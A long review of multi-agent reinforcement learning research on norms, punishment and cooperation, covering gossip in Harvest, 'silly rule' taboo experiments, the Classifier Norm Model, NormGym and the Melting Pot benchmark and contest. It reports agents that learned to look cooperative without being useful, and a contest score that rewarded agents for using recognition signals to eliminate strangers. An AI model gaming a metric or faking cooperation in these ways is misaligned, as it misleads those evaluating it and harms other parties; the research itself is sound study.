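This method requires less of the agents' owners than the others in this section, because nobody has to reveal or alter an agent's rewards. But the judge has to see every act and interpret it correctly, which is easy when there are only two possible moves. In Cleanup, however, a judge would have to decide whether an agent leaving the river is shirking or has just finished its turn. Chiva Gil lists such games as future work.

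Gossip can replace the central judge. In Wu and Silva's version of Harvest, agents form opinions of the agents they see. Eating one of the last two apples in view counts against an agent, as does firing at someone in good standing, while sparing one of those apples counts in its favour. Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a set distance. All the groups with reputations ended above 110 apples per agent, more than twice the harvest without reputations. The harvest was largest when opinions reached everyone, but it was shared less equally, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation was targeted everywhere. Local gossip kept most of the gain without making the shares less equal.

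The program adds each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step, so these agents did not have to discover that a good reputation is useful. A perfect reputation adds as much reward per step as one apple, far more than any group earned from actual apples. The experiment shows how agents behave when they are heavily rewarded for a good reputation, so it is closer to the work on envy and guilt than to Chiva Gil's.

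Wu and Silva also assume that gossip is truthful. Agents with rival owners would have an incentive to spread false reports about one another, and averaging opinions offers little protection if many sources are lying.

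## Do pointless rules help agents learn to enforce useful ones?

An agent that gains by punishing wrongdoers still has to learn how to do it. It must recognise offenders, catch up with them and aim well, and other agents have little reason to obey a rule until enough agents can do this reliably. Human societies also punish people for breaking many rules with no obvious use, such as rules about clothing, hairstyles and greetings, even though a short list of useful rules might seem easier to enforce.

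Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use "silly rules" to mean rules that bring no material benefit to anyone else when someone obeys them. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Their example of silly rules comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. He is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The rules are silly only in the technical sense, since the Awá connect them with masculinity, ancestors and the divine.

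### Seeing whether the group still punishes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces its important ones. Members meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim of an offence and the other as a bystander. An outsider then decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish offences when they are bystanders, and others never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Signalling that they are ready to punish slightly lowers punishers' payoffs at every meeting. Any member can leave permanently and receive 0 from then on.

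Leaving aside the cost of signalling, the group is worth staying in if more than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from experience. A member whose experience amounts to α punishers and β non-punishers estimates the share as α/(α + β). In a settled group, with α at 30 and β at 20, the estimate is 0.6, and one more non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. If a shock leaves members less sure of what they knew, with α at 1.2 and β at 0.8, the estimate is still 0.6, but one more non-punisher lowers it to 0.4. That is below one half, so members may leave a group that was worth staying in.

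Silly rules add meetings between members without displacing those that concern important rules. A meeting over a silly rule teaches a member as much about whether bystanders enforce rules as a meeting over an important one, and the member risks no loss as a victim. Members can therefore tell more easily whether their group enforces its rules, which is what "legible normativity" means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, members lose almost nothing from their remaining uncertainty once nearly all meetings concern silly rules.

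Signalling costs can cancel the benefit. If nine meetings in ten concern silly rules, a punisher signals ten times for every important meeting, which costs 0.2 in total at 0.02 per signal. When 60 percent of members punish, a victim gains 0.2 on average, and a member is the victim half the time, so an important meeting is worth only 0.1 on average. In simulations of settled groups at this signalling cost, those with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

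The silly rules helped when signals took little effort and members' beliefs had been shaken. About 75 percent of the groups in which nine in ten meetings involved silly rules survived for 250 important meetings per member, and on average they kept 50 of their 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. But when the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, the groups with many silly rules collapsed fastest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, because members are better off leaving a group with so few punishers.

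Everyone in this model knows the rules from the start, and punishers punish perfectly. The model therefore explains how people could learn about enforcement from silly rules, but not how those rules could affect anyone's ability to enforce.

### A taboo on a poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used deep reinforcement learning to study agents' ability to learn to enforce rules in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. They published a journal version with further tests, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, in January 2022.

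In each game, eight agents from a population of twelve forage for 1,000 steps. Berries of 24 colours grow on the map, and each gives a reward of 4 to the agent that eats it. The pink ones are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts to get a reward of only 1 from each berry. The game is not a social dilemma, because berries are plentiful enough that agents do not compete for them, and the poison harms only the agent that ate it. By the 2018 definition, a rule against eating pink berries would not be "important", since nobody else gains when an agent obeys it. Köster and colleagues use the word more loosely, for rules that directly affect welfare.

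The agents struggle with credit assignment. By the time the poison takes effect, an agent has eaten many other berries, and any of them could be the cause. People face similar problems. Some groups in Latin America add ash when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a dangerous disease. The cooks generally cannot explain the practice except as tradition. A taboo on pink berries could work the same way, because an agent would only have to learn that eating them brings punishment, which can come much sooner than the poison's effects.

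Some populations had no taboo, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had a taboo on both the poisonous berry and one harmless kind. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, it was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Every agent could fire a punishing beam, and a hit removed the mark.

| Target of the hit | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
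| marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If a fraction p of an agent's hits land on marked agents, its average reward per hit is

15p − 20(1 − p) = 35p − 20

This is positive only if p is above 20/35, or about 57 percent. An agent that hits six marked agents and four unmarked ones gains 10, while one that hits five of each loses 25. In practice, the agent has to be somewhat more accurate than that, because it could have spent that time eating.

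Potential offenders need much less certainty. Eating a forbidden berry adds 4 to an agent's reward and a hit subtracts 35, so even an agent that knows nothing about the poison does better to leave the berry alone once the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 percent.

### Accurate punishment came before obedience

The agents began by acting at random and first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. In the populations with a taboo, hits on marked agents then rose sharply as agents learned to punish. Others had no reason to obey the taboo until agents became good at punishing. Hits on marked agents later fell as agents ate fewer forbidden berries, so agents were punishing less because there were fewer offences.

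Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they soon spent less time poisoned, and their groups eventually earned more total reward than groups without a taboo, even after losses from punishment. Each correct hit lowers the group's total reward by 20, about as much as the poison takes from seven berries.

Adding the harmless berry to the taboo sped up this sequence. At first, agents broke the rules more often because twice as many kinds of berry were forbidden, which gave the others more practice at punishing. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one forbidden kind.

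To see whether the group gained overall, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations under each set of rules. Groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, and the gains in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The preprint has the same test results but numbers the periods inconsistently. In the other periods, the extra taboo brought no significant gain in total reward, although agents with it continued to spend less time poisoned. This may be partly because enforcing a useless rule reduced rewards. Agents may also have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which would have reduced their harvest.

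The preprint also reports that some populations with only the poison taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents after they had learned not to, while none of those with the extra taboo did. Such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning, and the researchers do not know why the extra taboo prevented it.

### Is practice the reason?

Köster and colleagues argue that a silly rule gives agents extra practice at punishing, a skill they can use to enforce all the rules. An agent chases and hits a marked neighbour in the same way whatever that neighbour ate, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately.

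In the journal version, populations with only the poison taboo that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be chance. The researchers also tested individual agents outside training, each in an empty room with a single object. Agents that had trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish a marked agent and more likely to leave a poisonous berry alone. This rules out the possibility that the difference came only from what their neighbours were doing.

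There is good evidence that practice helps agents learn to punish, but it does not show that the rule has to be pointless. The experiment has no condition in which the extra practice comes from a useful rule, such as a taboo on a second poisonous berry, which might train punishers equally well and also protect the group from another harm. Transfer is also unusually easy in this design because both offences leave the same mark. Agents that had to recognise each offence for themselves might gain less from practising on an unrelated one.

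In tests reported in the preprint but not the journal version, Köster and colleagues also varied the group size from six to ten agents, the number of kinds of berry from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison took effect from 50 to 150 steps. They expected the extra taboo to help more in larger groups, where agents see more offences and have less far to go to punish them. They also expected it to help more when a longer delay or more kinds of berry made the poison harder to identify. All three changes significantly affected the benefit, which tended to be larger where they had predicted, but none of the trends was steady. For example, the benefit peaked at eight agents, the standard group size. The researchers measured the benefit during the periods when the extra taboo had helped in the standard game, which may have favoured that setting.

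### What the environment did for the agents

The program chose the forbidden berries, marked every offender and rewarded any agent that punished one. The agents did not invent the taboos or work out who had broken them, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not how a norm arises.

Köster and colleagues defend the division of labour by comparing it to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker declared what was unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced it. The incentive to punish is harder to defend, and they acknowledge that they gave agents an "exogenously determined and hefty reward" for it. Without that reward, a correct hit would reduce the punisher's total reward by 20, and second-order free-riding would return. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents likewise learned to punish only when the environment gave them more reward for punishing than they lost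 by it. Köster and colleagues conjecture that if the program also marked agents that ignored an offence, others would learn to punish those agents too, but the program would then be rewarding that punishment as well.

The program also rewards agents for enforcing a rule whether or not the rule is useful, so they could presumably learn to enforce a harmful taboo too. A benefit to the group does not, on its own, explain why human societies have so many silly rules. As Köster and colleagues point out, an evolutionary explanation would also have to show that individuals who ignored such rules would not do better and spread.

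### Evidence since

No independent group appears to have repeated the berry experiment, but later studies are relevant to parts of the explanation. In people, habits of enforcement seem to carry over from one norm to another. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 Canadians how they would react to offences such as swearing at a daycare centre. The participants then saw how other people had reacted to different offences, mostly with one kind of punishment (gossip, avoidance or confrontation). When they judged the original offences again, they chose that punishment more often. However, they were choosing a response to an imagined scene rather than practising a difficult skill.

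People may also depend less on punishment than the berry agents did. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, in *Why people follow rules*, found that 55 to 70 percent of participants obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt no one. If many people obey without being punished, a group needs skilled punishers less, and silly rules that train punishers are less useful.

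Arbitrary rules can also confuse newcomers. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, describe silly rules as essential to a stable system of norms, but they did not test this. In their experiment, a language model joined a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an invented rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". When the group also had habits that it did not enforce, newcomers copied the habits as well as the rule, even when the researchers penalised them for copying the habits. The berry agents avoided this confusion because they were marked only when they broke a rule.

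Pointless norms can arise even when no one punishes violations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulated agents that assume everyone shares a set of norms and try to infer them from one another's behaviour. Many of the norms the agents converged on were silly, probably because the agents were programmed to avoid breaking any norm they believed in. Oldenburg and Tan did not test whether the silly norms helped the group, and such norms could arise this way without helping it.

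## Learning a norm from the group's public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues removed the predefined taboos used in the berry experiment, so no act in their games counts as an offence until agents begin to punish it. Their Classifier Norm Model, released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023, is a design for agents that must learn what their group punishes by observing its punishments.

### Two games with more than one way to cooperate

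In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant a berry in a different colour. Each agent gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. Half of the agents prefer red and the other half prefer green. A colour grows faster when more of the berries share it, so a map with a third of each colour produces berries at only a third of the rate of a single-colour map. The table shows what each agent would earn in the time a single-colour map takes to produce one berry per agent, if agents ate whatever they found and spent no time planting.

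| Berries on the map | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| all red | 2 | 1 |
| all green | 1 | 2 |
| all blue | 1 | 1 |
| a third of each | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Every agent does better with any single colour than with the mix, but the agents disagree about which colour it should be.

The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other, and they don't grow at all if the agents clean both kinds equally. So the agents have to agree on which kind to clean, and enough of them have to clean it.

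Both games combine a start-up problem and a free-rider problem, which call for different remedies. Early on, an agent that plants red while its neighbours plant green achieves almost nothing, so it has reason to fear that its work will be wasted. Once most agents are planting red, each would rather eat while the others plant. These motives are the fear and greed described earlier for social dilemmas.

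*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original Allelopathic Harvest and used experiments to separate free-riding from the start-up problem. The experiments used 24 ordinary learners and five berry colours. When all the berries started out in one colour, the agents left them that way and ate as much as the map could produce, even if their preferences differed. When the colours started out mixed and all the agents preferred the same one, they stopped planting it once it covered about 58 percent of the map, a shortfall caused by free-riding. The harvest was lowest when the colours started out mixed and four equal groups each preferred a different one. In that case, the agents replanted over one another's work, and the start-up problem caused the additional loss.

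### What every agent can see

In both of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, agents can fire a beam at a neighbour within range. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes 10 from its reward and removes it for another 25 steps. Whenever an agent could hit a neighbour, the model counts firing as disapproval of the neighbour's behaviour and not firing as approval.

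After every step, all agents receive a list of these opportunities. Each entry gives the two agents, the picture the potential punisher saw, and whether that agent fired. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a Markov game with public sanctions. The list could represent gossip that reaches everyone at once, or a database in which cars record every honk.

The agents do not see one another's policies or rewards, whereas inequity-averse agents usually need to see others' rewards. Not needing this information makes the design more practical for systems with different owners. The design could also include people, since a human driver can sanction others by honking but cannot publish a reward signal.

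The pictures are informative because agents change colour according to what they have recently done. An agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats without planting tends to turn grey. The program therefore still shows what an agent has been doing, but no longer shows whether it was wrong. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to seeing a child with chocolate all over their face and knowing about the theft without having witnessed it. This limits the agents to learning norms about behaviour that leaves a visible trace.

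### The classifier and the inner reward

Each agent uses the public list to train its own classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. It takes in a picture and puts out a probability *p* that an agent in that position would fire. If *z* is 1 when the agent fired and 0 when it did not, the loss for one entry is

−z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p)

This is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits what happened. If the classifier outputs 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, when the agent fired, and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, when it held fire. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

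The agent's policy receives the classifier's verdict along with the current picture. The agent also gets an inner reward each time it punishes:

- +α if its classifier predicts punishment (p is at least 0.5)
- −β if its classifier predicts no punishment (p is below 0.5)

An agent that does not fire receives neither a reward nor a penalty. In Allelopathic Harvest, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4. In the cleaning game, α is 1, β is 2, and an apple is worth 1.

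The inner reward applies only to punishing, so agents get no inner reward for obeying. They learn to comply because they lose food and reward when they are hit. The designers do not choose what the agents punish, but they do reward them for punishing, which removes second-order free-riding by assumption, much as in the taboo experiment. They justify this reward with evidence that people are motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of.

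### How a slight habit becomes a norm

Punishments are much rarer than missed opportunities to punish. To compensate, Vinitsky and colleagues train the classifier on samples of 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments, and give each set the same total weight. As a result, the classifier's output exceeds 0.5 whenever agents punish what is in the picture more often than average, and should not be read as the actual chance of punishment.

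Suppose half of the neighbours within range are grey, and agents fire at 4 percent of the grey ones and 2 percent of the coloured ones. A well-trained classifier would output about 0.57 for a grey neighbour and 0.40 for a coloured one. Every agent would receive an inner reward for hitting grey neighbours and a penalty for hitting coloured ones, even though the group had been leaving 96 percent of the grey ones alone. Agents would respond by hitting grey neighbours more often, which would widen the difference in the next round of data. Vinitsky and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it helps explain what they call the "bandwagon" effect, in which groups magnify weak patterns that arose by chance.

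The same process can address both problems. If agents come to punish grey neighbours, they discourage free-riding, and if they also punish neighbours that plant an unusual colour, they push the group towards a single colour.

### More agreement from the same amount of punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and the cleaning game ten times, and compared their agents with ordinary learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the map on average. In the cleaning game, the groups favoured one kind of pollution over the other. Collective return rose in both games. It includes the losses from hits but not the agents' inner reward for punishing, so the increase did not come from counting that reward.

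Agents with the classifier hit each other about as often as ordinary learners did in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement did not come from less fighting. Ordinary learners also use the beam, mostly to compete for food, and the classifier appears to have changed whom the agents hit. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents that were grey or had planted the second most common colour were more likely to be punished than those that had planted the most common one, and the classifier increased this difference.

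The runs varied a lot around the average. Most of the learning happened in the first 100 million steps, and one group later went back to free-riding completely.

The agents also learned to look cooperative without being useful. When nearly all the berries were already one colour, an agent had little left to plant, so it turned grey after eating and its neighbours mistook it for a free-rider. Agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. To keep the norm useful, Vinitsky and colleagues had to notice the problem and change the rules so that agents rarely turned grey once one colour dominated.

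### What the model depends on

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by changing them one at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change.

Most importantly, each classifier stops learning after a fixed number of steps. Without this freeze, collective return rose sharply but soon decayed. One possible reason is that once free-riding becomes rare, most of the remaining hits land on cooperators by accident, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. Giving punishments half the total weight in training could make this worse. Another possible reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about cases it no longer encounters. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

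Freezing the classifier makes the model less convincing as an account of how norms last. Human groups keep their norms while continuing to learn about them, but these agents needed a designer to decide when they should stop learning what is right and wrong. The researchers chose that point by observing when the classifier became accurate in a run without the freeze.

Public information also helped. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they observed themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than those that saw every sanction. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) objects that sanctions in real life may be private, which would leave too few examples to train a classifier. This result partly answers that objection, because the model seems to lose only some of its benefit when sanctions are private.

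Finally, the researchers set both α and β to 0.9. An agent could then gain by going against its classifier and hitting a neighbour if that won it an extra apple worth 1. The return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

None of these tests gave agents a fixed, arbitrary classifier along with the same intrinsic reward. Such a test would show how much of the gain comes from learning the norm and how much from rewarding agents for enforcing any shared rule.

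### The berry that nobody preferred

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries. Agents that preferred red or green would have earned twice as much per berry in a group that settled on their preferred color, and no agent would have been worse off if the whole group had switched from blue to red or green.

A blue norm can begin by chance. If agents plant many blue berries early on and punish grey neighbours, their classifiers learn that planting blue is acceptable and that not planting is an offence. Agents then plant blue to avoid punishment, which makes blue berries grow faster and gives everyone another reason to plant them. A single agent that switched to red would risk punishment and get only a few slow-growing red berries.

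Other factors besides punishment probably help keep blue in place. In the 2020 game, Köster and colleagues found that agents that all preferred red made little effort to change a map that started out yellow. But in a longer run with mixed colours, agents that preferred blue and yellow gradually switched to planting red, the favourite of the largest group. A frozen classifier may make such a shift harder, because it keeps rewarding agents for punishing whatever the group punished when it stopped learning. Vinitsky and colleagues still saw some drift among the mostly blue groups, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

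*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why poor norms can last. In this theory, a norm combines a rule for how to act with an expectation of how others will act. To be stable, the rule has to be the best response to others who behave as expected, but it does not have to be the best rule available to the group. Boyd and Richerson's older result, that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, supports the same conclusion.

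The blue outcome is still better than an even mix, so calling it a simple failure would be misleading. The agents agreed on a norm, but the model has no step in which they compare it with alternatives. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) includes such a step. The program makes small random changes to a group's rules for rewarding and punishing different roles, and keeps a change if it raises the group's average payoff, minus a penalty for complicated rules. A selection process like this would probably replace blue with red or green, but in that process the designers choose what counts as a better norm.

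Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this a strength for modelling human societies, which have many such norms. It is also a good reason for anyone building useful agents not to treat agreement as a sign of success.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Tossing a coin between red and green would give each agent 1.5 on average, which is more than they would get from blue, the only single colour that treats both halves of the group alike. The coin toss is fair to both halves because their positions are symmetric. When positions are not symmetric, people can reasonably disagree about which outcome is fair.

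Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this harder case. Suppose two agents can cooperate for payoffs of 4 and 1 or for payoffs of 2 each, and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first option has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin between the two gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another standard measure of a good bargain. Each choice follows from an impartial principle, so two well-meaning developers could train their agents to insist on different choices.

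To test this, Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Agents trained with methods designed to encourage cooperation usually cooperated with unfamiliar partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where it is clear what cooperation means. In games with several competing ways to cooperate, pairs did somewhat worse when both agents followed the same principle and much worse when they followed different ones. In a version of the Coin Game, some agents treated a partner that followed a different fairness principle as a defector and punished it.

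Members of a group that uses the Classifier Norm Model learn together, so they can settle on a colour without discussing what is fair. If one group settled on red and another on green, each group's frozen classifiers might lead it to punish the other's cooperators.

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent several acceptable principles. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner is following a different principle from its own, and if so, it picks again from its list. In the simpler of the two bargaining games, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable principle in common. But a partner that accepts only one principle can exploit this flexibility, because an agent that accepts both will end up following that one.

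### What later work has built on the model

Later researchers kept the idea that agents can learn norms from public reactions, but many dropped the slow trial-and-error learning. Oldenburg and Tan report that their rule-inferring agents need orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions, partly because the rule-inferring agents start with more knowledge, including a set of possible rules and a working model of the environment.

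Sarkar and colleagues studied institutions, which can help agents learn a norm when sanctions are hard to observe. In their simulated farming community, chieftains announce which crop everyone should harvest, and a newcomer controlled by a language model has to learn which chieftain the others obey. The newcomer compares each chieftain's advice with the criticism it expects from the community. When the community followed one of the chieftains, the newcomer picked the approved crop at least 90 percent of the time, more reliably than an agent without this procedure. However, the established members followed fixed scripts, so the experiment does not test how a group forms a norm.

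In the Classifier Norm Model, a hit both hurts its target and provides an example for everyone's classifier. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) emphasises the second function. On this view, a sanction need not affect its target at all, since people can maintain their idea of a norm just by hearing that others were criticised. The theory treats a separately trained classifier as compatible with its own account, in which a person's memories of such events fill the classifier's role. A follow-up, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), argues that standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining how people learn norms by watching others.

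Current language models have trouble with this too. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed them as newcomers in simulated communities, each with a hidden and arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. A red cross, visible to everyone, appeared on anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps of observing and taking part, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3 percent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 percent, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than following it.

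The models learned most from their own violations, less from those of others and almost nothing from observing others behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly treated a certain kind of move as forbidden. It observed other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but corrected this only after receiving a penalty itself. The Classifier Norm Model does train on unpunished behavior, counting every unpunished encounter as approval. However, its agents need tens of millions of steps to learn what a newcomer in *NormGym* has to learn in 200.

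## Testing whether cooperation carries over to unfamiliar partners

The newcomers in *NormGym* had to fit into a community they had never trained with. Most of the learning agents described so far were tested with the same partners they had trained with.

Good results among agents that trained together are weak evidence that they can cooperate in general, since they can come to depend on one another's habits. Suppose one agent in seven-player Cleanup learns to clean the river and the other six learn to eat apples. The group may earn a high reward, but six of its members have never learned what to do when nobody cleans. Agents that always cooperate can also score well in training, where they never meet agents that would exploit them.

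In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced a suite of tests for whether cooperation carries over to unfamiliar partners. They give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and does not know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to do well in both cases, among human drivers and rival makes they never encountered in training.

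### The Melting Pot protocol

Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate (the game's map, objects and rules) with a background population of unfamiliar agents. The agents under test are called the focal population. Researchers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the background agents. During the test, the focal agents can react to what they see but cannot update their policies.

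In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. These scenarios test whether a cooperative group can withstand a few strangers, such as free-riders who join a game of Cleanup. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the focal agents have to adapt to the majority's customs. One visitor scenario uses Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game from the previous section. Four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve agents that plant green ones. The four are too few to change the colour of the map, so they do best by planting green too. The 2021 version also has a "universalization" test, in which copies of one agent fill every place in the game.

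For each game, the program draws the focal players at random from the focal population and may draw the same agent more than once. This penalises populations with a fixed division of labour. If the population consists of one cleaner and six eaters, a scenario with six focal players will have no focal cleaner in about 40 percent of games. A population does better if its members can switch jobs depending on what the others are doing.

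The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the m focal players:

(1/m) × Σ Rᵢ

The sum includes only the focal players' rewards, not those of the background agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that the aim was to have one measure for the whole suite. The total reward of all players would not work because it is always zero in the purely competitive games.

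To compare scores across games, the researchers rescale each score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", which has an advantage over focal agents because it trains directly on the test scenario.

### How designers build the strangers

The suite needs many kinds of unfamiliar partner, and programming each one by hand would take a long time. The designers therefore train most of these background agents, which they call bots, by reinforcement learning. They decide how a bot should behave and reward it for matching events in the game, such as cleaning up waste. Bots have a much easier learning task than the focal agents, because the focal agents learn only from the images they see and the game's own rewards.

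For more complicated behaviour, the designers train a "puppet", a network that learns to pursue whatever goal they give it. During training, the goal changes at random intervals. During the test, a short hand-written script switches the puppet between goals. One Cleanup bot made this way cleans only when other players are cleaning. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, some bots cooperate until others have defected on them a set number of times, then defect for the rest of the game.

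Bots also have to behave as intended with focal agents they have never played with. The designers therefore train some bots alongside agents that pursue only the game's ordinary rewards, as a focal agent might. They then test each bot in 10 to 30 games with other bots and reject it if it does not behave as trained.

### What standard algorithms scored

The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates, for two to sixteen players. Version 2.0 has more than 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates and lets players in the same game have different roles.

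Both teams tested three learning algorithms: A3C, which Hughes and colleagues had used in Harvest and Cleanup; V-MPO, another general-purpose method; and OPRE, a method designed for games with several players. They trained each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, in which every agent received the group's average reward.

In the 2021 tests, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE did about as well as the selfish versions in Stag Hunt with their training partners. With strangers, the prosocial versions scored much closer to random. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in the 2022 tests, prosocial agents were among the best in Stag Hunt, so the earlier failure may have depended on details of the algorithms or on chance.

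Selfish agents did better on average than prosocial ones across the Melting Pot suite in both years. Cleanup was the clearest exception, because only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random there. An agent would have to be generous with some partners and guarded with others to do well throughout the suite.

In version 2.0, all the algorithms scored close to random in the cooking games, in a capture-the-flag game and in games based on rock-paper-scissors. They beat random play in most other games but could still have scored much higher.

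The ranking of the algorithms is less reliable. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but a modified A3C came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues mainly credit a component called PopArt, which helps a network learn from rewards of very different sizes. V-MPO already had PopArt in 2021, and they added it to A3C for the 2022 test. The 2021 results also came from one training run per game, compared with three in 2022.

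The rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner, all the algorithms scored high although none of them learned to cooperate. Random play loses so much that mutual defection looks good by comparison. If random play earned −100, a defecting agent 0 and the best agent 5, the defector would get a rescaled score of 0.95. The top of the scale can also be too low. In one Cleanup scenario, the exploiter did no better than random play, which makes other agents look better than they are.

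### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that attracted more than 600 people in over 100 teams. Each team had to submit a focal population for each of four games.

| Game | Players | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 7 | clean a river or eat apples |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | plant and eat berries of competing colours |
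| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then meet for a payoff |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | claim walls, which earn reward, and defend them |

Teams developed their agents on 22 public scenarios, whose background bots they could study. The organisers held back 51 others for the final. For ten days before the final, 23 teams tested their agents on 12 of these, saw their scores and could make changes. Almost a quarter of the final scenarios were therefore not entirely new to these teams, although they never saw the code for the bots in them. The organisers also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended.

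Eight of the 23 finalists scored above the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0. Several of the eight used reinforcement learning, but the winning team wrote its policies by hand, with a separate program for each game. The games' rules are fairly easy to understand, so the team could watch its agents play, find a weakness and correct it.

In Cleanup, the winning agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest became harvesters. A cleaner could switch to eating apples if it saw no waste for a while or if enough other players were already in the water. Because the agents assigned jobs after the game started, random selection of the players did not upset their division of labour.

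Lining up also let the agents identify members of their own group. In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents began by turning and firing their wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a stranger and later tried to shoot strangers they could reach. Other teams used similar signals. The organisers describe one game in which two focal agents removed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

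### How the score rewarded removing strangers

Suppose two focal agents and a stranger would earn 100 each if they left one another alone. If the focal agents remove the stranger and take over its territory, they might earn 140 each after the cost of fighting. The total for all three players would fall from 300 to 280, but the contest would rate the focal population as better at cooperating because its per-capita return would rise from 100 to 140.

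Teams whose agents learned by trial and error could see the same incentive. One team thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect on everyone else, but it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone because it had no good way to tell the two groups apart. Another team planned for its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour. It confused the codes for red and blue, discovered the mistake on the last day and did badly in that game.

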